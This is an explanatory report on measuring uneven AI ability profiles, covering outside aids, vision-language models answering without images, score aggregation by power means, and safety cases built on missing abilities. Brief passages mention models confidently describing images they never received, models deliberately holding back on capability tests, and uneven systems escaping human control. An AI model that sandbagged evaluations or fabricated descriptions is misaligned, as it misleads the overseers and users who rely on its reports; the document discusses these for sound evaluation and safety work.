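An enumeration in the prompt is an outside aid, and many deployed systems rely on such aids all the time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two common ones as "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to cover a serious weakness and make a system look more general than it is. Developers put a long history of documents and conversations into the prompt because the model can't store new memories, and they attach a search tool because the model doesn't recall facts reliably. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, search also hides the lack of a memory for the system's own experiences that it can keep updating.

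One objection to long prompts is that they are expensive, strain the model's attention and stop working once a task builds up days or weeks of material. This is easy to test, because if the objection is right, success should fall as the history grows. An evaluator could ask an assistant about things a user told it yesterday, last week and last month, and see where it begins to fail.

Reynolds proposes withdrawing the aid in stages. The evaluator tests the system with all its aids, then with damaged ones (for example, with 30% of a database missing or corrupted), and then with none. He gives two hypothetical systems that both score 80% with all their aids. The first drops to 70% with damaged aids and 65% with none, and he calls its aid compensatory. The second drops to 45% and then 20%, and he calls its aid a contortion. He suggests cut-offs of under 20 points lost at each step for compensation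 and over 30 points lost at the first step for contortion, but no data support these yet.

He also wants the ability profile to have a similar shape with and without the aid. He measures this with the index (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two profiles, and an aid should score above 0.7 to count as compensatory. This part of the test is too lenient. If retrieval in Reynolds's example profile of ten abilities were 80 with an aid and 20 without it, and the other scores stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.44 and the index 0.72. The system would pass despite losing most of one ability. The test should use the drop in the affected ability instead.

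There is also a good case for not removing aids at all, because a deployed system includes them and its users never use the bare model. *a bad definition of agi*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, imagines an AI made of four parts that are each stupid alone but intelligent together. Testing the parts separately would miss what they can do together. The post also asks why step-by-step reasoning is not a contortion, since it uses skill in writing to make up for weak logic. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed step-by-step reasoning when they tested GPT-5 but did not allow tools in the memory tests. Reynolds himself accepts that notebooks and calculators make people more capable, and that nobody calls this fake.

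The right test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the search tool is available 99% of the time, Reynolds's two invented systems would succeed on 79.9% and 79.4% of requests, which hardly matters to a deployer. If a customer's security rules forbid the tool, they would succeed on 65% and 20%. An evaluator making a claim about the deployed product needs to test it with its aids, including how it behaves when one fails, while a claim about what the model itself has learned requires testing without them.

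### Right answers without the picture

A test can unintentionally let a strong ability make up for a missing one. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face, which showed that Hans was reading people's expressions.

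Vision-language models can similarly answer many questions about images without seeing them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models from late 2025 a set of 200 questions about images but withheld the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without them.

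That ratio includes lucky guesses. On a question with five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time. The table corrects for guessing on MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images, using Asadi and colleagues' counts for three models.

| Model | With image | Without image | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
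| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

On two other benchmarks, the corrected shares for these models range from 31% to 64%. The effect is smaller than the headline figure suggests, but still large. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro also conflict with the paper's claim that every model scored more without the images than the images added. By these counts, it scored 32.1% without the images and gained 36.7 points with them.

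A model can score well on a medical imaging benchmark using only the text of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it scored higher than every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. The model can't read X-rays, so a hospital that chose a system by this score could end up with one that has learned only how the questions are written.

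Training may encourage the habit. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the best possible model that ignores the image with the best one that uses it. With L for the average training error,

$$L_{\text{text only}} - L_{\text{best}} = \beta$$

where β is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most answers are predictable from the question, β is small and ignoring the image costs almost nothing. Because these models usually start from a well-trained language model, the text side is already close to its best, which leaves little error for the vision side to learn from. A strong ability can thus keep a weak one from developing. The size of the problem varies enormously: across ten domains, the image added as little as 1.2 points of accuracy and as much as 77.3.

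### Telling a shortcut from compensation

When evaluators remove an image to test how well a model can answer without it, they should leave the prompt unchanged. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Telling the model that the image is missing can therefore understate how well it answers without one.

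Discarding every question that any model answers correctly without the image overcorrects. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and kept only 23% of MicroVQA. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter would discard about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. The filter also favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

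A model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer either. Mitchell's group asked models to state the rule behind their answers to visual puzzles presented as text. About 30% of the models' correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 10% of people's. Checking the stated rule catches some shortcuts, but a model that describes an X-ray it never received can still give a sensible explanation of the right answer.

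Swapping the image is a stronger test, and works like the false enumeration in the planning study. The evaluator asks the same question with the right image, with no image, and with a similar image that changes the correct answer. A model that uses the image should change its answer to match the swapped image, while a model that relies on the wording will give the same answer all three times.

Testing for real compensation takes one more comparison, because compensation uses the strong ability and the weak one together. Suppose a model gets a smudged word in a contract right 30% of the time from the surrounding text alone, 20% from the legible letters alone, and 80% from both. It is combining them, and its knowledge of contracts is making up for poor reading. If a second model gets 80% from the surrounding text with or without the letters, the letters contribute nothing. Both models score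 80% when given both sources, but the second relies only on the surrounding text, so it will also write "thirty days" where the page has "ninety".

A program around the model can run some of these checks while the system is in use. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart images in which a controlling program compared each model's original answers with its answers when the question was reworded and when the image was removed. The combined system stopped describing absent images entirely and kept its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still had that fault. An evaluator would need to test the models both alone and within the system to avoid underrating the system and to learn how much it depends on the controlling program.

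## Turning an uneven profile into a score or a decision

People who have to rank models, buy one or approve its release can't act on a list of eight or ten ability levels until they decide how far a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. Every overall score includes that decision. A plain average lets ten points gained in one area make up for ten points lost in any other, while a rule that requires a pass in every area rejects a model that fails in one, however strong it is elsewhere.

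### From the average to the minimum

The power mean covers both extremes and everything between them. To calculate it, raise each score to the power p, average the results and take the p-th root:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

This formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of the scores) replaces it there. The lower p is, the more the weakest score counts. The table shows each mean's result for a system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a situation in which that mean would be a sensible choice.

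| Mean | p | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.63 | Each request needs only one of the abilities, and the three kinds of request are equally common |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.43 | Every task needs all three, and the parts succeed or fail independently |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.25 | The scores are speeds, and the system does equal amounts of each kind of work in turn |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | The user needs a certain level in every ability |

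If the scores are pages per minute, for example, one page of each kind takes 1.1, 1.1 and 10 minutes, so the overall rate is 0.25 pages per minute. If they are chances of success on three parts of a task, the chance of finishing is their product, 0.08. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as that product, but its value, 0.43, is not the chance of finishing.

A second system that scores 0.6 on all three abilities gets 0.6 under every mean. It ranks below the uneven system under the arithmetic mean and above it under the other three. Which system ranks higher therefore depends only on p, and the order switches at a p of about 0.8.

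### The dispute over the AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their AGI score is the arithmetic mean of ten areas, and GPT-5 scored 57 points despite a zero for memory storage. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which would be a reason to choose a low p. They acknowledge this tension with the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage. With ten equal areas, that system would need full marks in the other nine, yet they write that it would suffer from a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

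*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the plain average with the average of the power mean over all values of p from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

A system with equal scores everywhere loses nothing under this formula, and an uneven one loses more the weaker its weakest areas are. The table gives the recomputed scores out of 100. (The paper's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.)

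| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so the paper replaces every zero with a tiny constant. This is why GPT-5 scores 16 rather than 0 in the middle column. That score corresponds to a constant of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, and a constant of one hundredth would have given 39.

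The final score of 24 hardly depends on that constant as long as it is tiny, since using a true zero would give about 22. But it depends heavily on whether GPT-5 gets any points for memory storage. If a grader gave it one of the ten available points, the plain average would rise only from 58 to 59, and the average over p would rise from 24 to about 49. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different scores. That variation is tolerable for a plain average, but one disputed point for memory storage could double the average over p.

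The range of p matters as much. GPT-5 scores almost nothing at any negative p, so including the negative half of the range nearly halves its score. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would have given about 46. The paper's reason for stopping at −1 is practical: at lower values the score depends on little except the weakest area, and at higher values it can hide a severe deficit. This range is a reasonable compromise for a summary, but it isn't evidence that AI systems' abilities combine this way.

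The paper supports the stricter score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%. GPT-5's stricter score of 24 is closer to those results than 58 is. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit. If the puzzles had been easier, the results would have been closer to 58.

The same choice of how to average comes up within each of the ten areas. GPT-5 scores 70 for on-the-spot reasoning under a weighted arithmetic mean of its narrower skills, but 19 under a weighted geometric mean. The score falls because GPT-5 gets zero on one skill, working out an unstated rule from feedback, which counts for only a tenth of the area. Its hearing score falls from 60 to about 1 in the same way. Under a strict mean, a model's score therefore tends to drop whenever someone divides an area more finely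 and finds a zero.

### Weights don't make an ability indispensable

Reynolds objects to the equal weights instead. He argues that calling all areas equally important is a strong claim, and that a system that can't retain anything is worse off than one that is just slow. He proposes weighting each ability partly by how closely it correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly by whether other abilities depend on it. Evaluators would report the weighted score beside the equal-weight score, with a range showing how much the weighted score changes as the balance between these two factors shifts.

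Reynolds's illustrative weights run from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. They raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64. Memory storage, the weakness that prompted his objection, gets only 7%, less than under equal weights. He calls the weights a revisable starting point, and experiments on AI systems may produce better ones. But no weight in an arithmetic mean can make an ability indispensable. Even if memory counted for 30%, a system without any could still score 70. Someone who believes that nothing can replace memory needs to use a lower p or set a separate minimum for memory.

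The theory behind the ten areas doesn't settle the matter either. Hendrycks and colleagues took the areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which is older than the debate about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this in their favour, because a system can't pass by excelling only in a convenient subset. It also distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. Research on people supports the list of areas much better than it supports any particular score.

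There is also an argument for penalising unevenness less. *a bad definition of agi* considers two readings of the claim Hendrycks and colleagues make about their test, that some AGIs would get 100% or that all of them would. It rejects the second because a generally capable system might use its strengths to cover a weakness and never pass the matching part. If such workarounds succeed reliably on real work, a low p penalises a system for something that doesn't hold it back, but the penalty is fair if they fail as soon as conditions change. The withdrawal tests that Reynolds proposes for outside aids could help tell which is true of a given system.

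*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports level and unevenness as two separate numbers. It expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, then uses the mean for level and the spread for unevenness. In a two-test example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 1.02 below in visual puzzles, which gives a mean of 0.49 and a spread of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and a spread of 0.91. The paper caps every score, for instance at 3, so that one very large strength can't dominate the mean.

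A reader still can't tell from two numbers which ability is weak. The scores also use different human baselines, expert contestants for mathematics and ordinary participants for the puzzles. Comparing the models with ordinary adults on both would have made them look more uneven.

### What a weakness means in real use

Justifying a choice of p requires evidence about how weaknesses affect actual work, and there is little of it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and compare a system with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. By their definition, a system that falls behind people in one faculty lacks human generality. They think researchers still have to find out how such a weakness would affect the system in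 use. On theoretical grounds, they expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people.

Burnell and colleagues propose no overall score. One of their example profiles is above the human median in all ten faculties, which is a much higher standard than being an average person. If scores on the faculties were normally distributed and every pair correlated at 0.5 across people, only 1 person in 11 would meet it. Most people hold jobs without meeting that standard, so falling below the median in one faculty can't by itself show that a system is unfit for a particular job.

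They also insist on testing a system in the workflow where it will be used. Such tests could supply the missing evidence about p. If researchers had the profiles of many uneven systems and their results on the same real work, they could check which value of p best predicts those results. The best value would probably differ between kinds of work.

### Choosing a system for a job

Prunty and colleagues connect the ability profiles of their six models to particular kinds of work. They collected 539 questionnaires from employees in six occupational groups and kept 410 after quality checks. Each participant picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, coding and building rapport. For each activity they designed a "robot helper" by choosing the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. The average points became the weights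 w in a suitability score:

$$S = \Big(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \theta_k = e^{c_k}$$

Here c is a system's level on an ability, measured on the same scale as the profiles. The researchers use p = 0 and describe it as allowing modest compensation. But because of the exponential, the logarithm of S at p = 0 is the weighted arithmetic mean of the levels. With equal weights, a one-level surplus in one ability fully offsets a one-level shortfall in another. Whether a mean is strict therefore depends on the scale as well as on p.

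The user chooses the value of p rather than measuring it. Its role is closely related to that of τ, the setting for test items. On the scale of levels, a suitability score with p = −1 follows the same formula as the soft minimum with τ = 1, except that it uses importance weights and ignores demands. The researchers estimated the profiles using a rule under which the weakest ability largely decides the result, but compared systems using one that lets strengths freely offset weaknesses. A user who believes the weakest ability also largely decides performance on the job should try p = −1.

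Suppose an activity depends only on language and action planning, in equal measure. The table shows the logarithm of the suitability score for two of the six models, calculated from their estimated levels.

| p | GPT-4o-mini (language 4.93, planning 0.03) | GPT-5-nano (language 2.22, planning 1.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 2.48 | 1.78 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 1.69 |

Whether GPT-4o-mini is the better choice depends on whether its command of language can make up for its poor planning. The questionnaire can't settle this, because its questions covered how important each ability is, not whether another ability could replace it.

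The choice of p mattered less for the real activities. As p varied from −2 to 2, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of systems kept the same order on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 17 of the 18 activities. The exception was administrative work, where another system overtook it only at p = 2, the setting that gives the most weight to standout strengths.

This is reassuring for someone choosing among these six systems, but it doesn't show that p is unimportant in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large lead in action planning, a group of abilities that many of the activities rely on. A buyer choosing between two systems with opposite strengths would have no such clear winner. The ranking is also less certain than its stability suggests. When the analysis allowed for uncertainty in both the weights and the profiles, on average only 5.8 of the 15 pairs kept their order and also had 95% intervals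 that didn't overlap.

Workers may also overlook abilities they use without noticing. They seldom chose object permanence, for example, so a system's weakness there hardly lowers its score. If nobody chooses an ability, its weight is zero and a weakness in it can't lower the score at any value of p. But at a very low p, the lowest level decides the score even if only one worker gave that ability a few points. A user who wants a strict rule should therefore first check which abilities the activity needs.

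The scores only compare systems with each other. They weight each ability by its importance but leave out the level the job demands, so even the top-scoring system may not be good enough. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which systems to pilot. If a job has one clear requirement, such as never missing a termination clause, it is simpler to set a minimum for that requirement and compare the systems that meet it on everything else.

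### When a missing ability makes a model safe

An overall score, whether strict or lenient, is a poor guide to danger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run major cyberattacks could arrive before AGI. Such a system might score zero on long-term memory and therefore very low under any strict mean.

A more specific argument is that a model can't do a harmful task because it lacks an ability the task needs. This holds only if nothing can replace that ability. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or working through a cyber exploit takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field together. A missing ability is therefore relevant, but the model may not have to supply every ability itself.

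Developers already cite what their models can't do as evidence that they are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that breaks the claim "this model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm" into a list of capability limits and gives evidence that the model stays below each. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient.

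Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out this kind of argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the ways a model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically skilled person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system. Finally, the developer runs these tests in several settings, which can include people working with the model, and shows that the model doesn't raise the attacker to the level of a more skilled one.

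The template relies on a model's failure at whole tasks, which is stronger evidence than a low level on one ability. A separate planning test can't show whether a model's knowledge of code makes up for poor planning, but an exercise that needs both can. The developer still has to show that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues want the case to list such doubts as "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

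One proposed shortcut is to test the easiest routes to harm first, on the grounds that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This works if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for the model as for people, so it is risky for uneven systems. A model could struggle to click through an unfamiliar interface, and so fail an exercise that human beginners find simple, yet still find flaws in source code that most professionals would miss. The developer should also test some hard tasks that suit the model's strengths.

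Outside aids can remove the limit that a weak ability places on a model. Suppose an attack needs a sound plan and correct execution, and a model has a 5% chance of producing the plan and an 80% chance of carrying it out. Under the product rule, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. Adding a planner that is right 90% of the time raises the success rate to 72%. The more strictly the weakest ability limits a model, the more an attacker gains by supplying that ability.

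A person can also make up for an ability the model lacks. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may pose less risk of escaping human control, because it still depends on people to do what it can't. That is plausible when those people want to prevent harm, but someone misusing the model will willingly supply what it lacks. So even when a weakness is good evidence against loss of control, it can be poor evidence against misuse.

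In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) question declaring a model safe because tests before release found no problem. They argue that engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the case for its safety. They want AI developers to consider hazards from the start, for instance by changing the training to limit knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons, and to keep the safety case up to date until the system is retired. If developers deliberately left an ability out and know how they did it, that is better evidence of safety than a test in which the ability happened not to appear. Even so, an attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in a document. The model that Merullo and colleagues edited, for example, answered questions well when it had the source text.

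Anyone who wants to rely on a missing ability can check the argument in this order:

1. Specify the harmful task, who would attempt it, and what skills, money, tools and access to the model they would have.
2. List the ways of doing the task, including ones that suit a machine better than a person. If any of them avoids the missing ability, the argument fails for that route.
3. Test the ability directly, using items that require little else and the best prompts and settings available. Rule out failures caused by the answer format or by a model holding back.
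4. Work out what the failures leave open. Fifty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. At a rate of just 1%, an attacker who can check each result and make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.
5. Look for offsetting. Test tasks that combine the weak ability with the model's greatest strengths, and see whether versions with more of those strengths do better.
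6. Supply the missing ability with a planner, a search tool, another model or a suitable person. If success rises sharply, the case has to show that attackers can't get the same help.
7. Test the whole task, or the closest safe substitute, with those aids in place, and explain why the substitute is close enough.
8. Decide in advance what would reopen the case, such as a new tool, further training or a cheaper model with the missing ability. Goemans and colleagues add that developers need more foresight before releasing a model openly, because they can't recall the copies.
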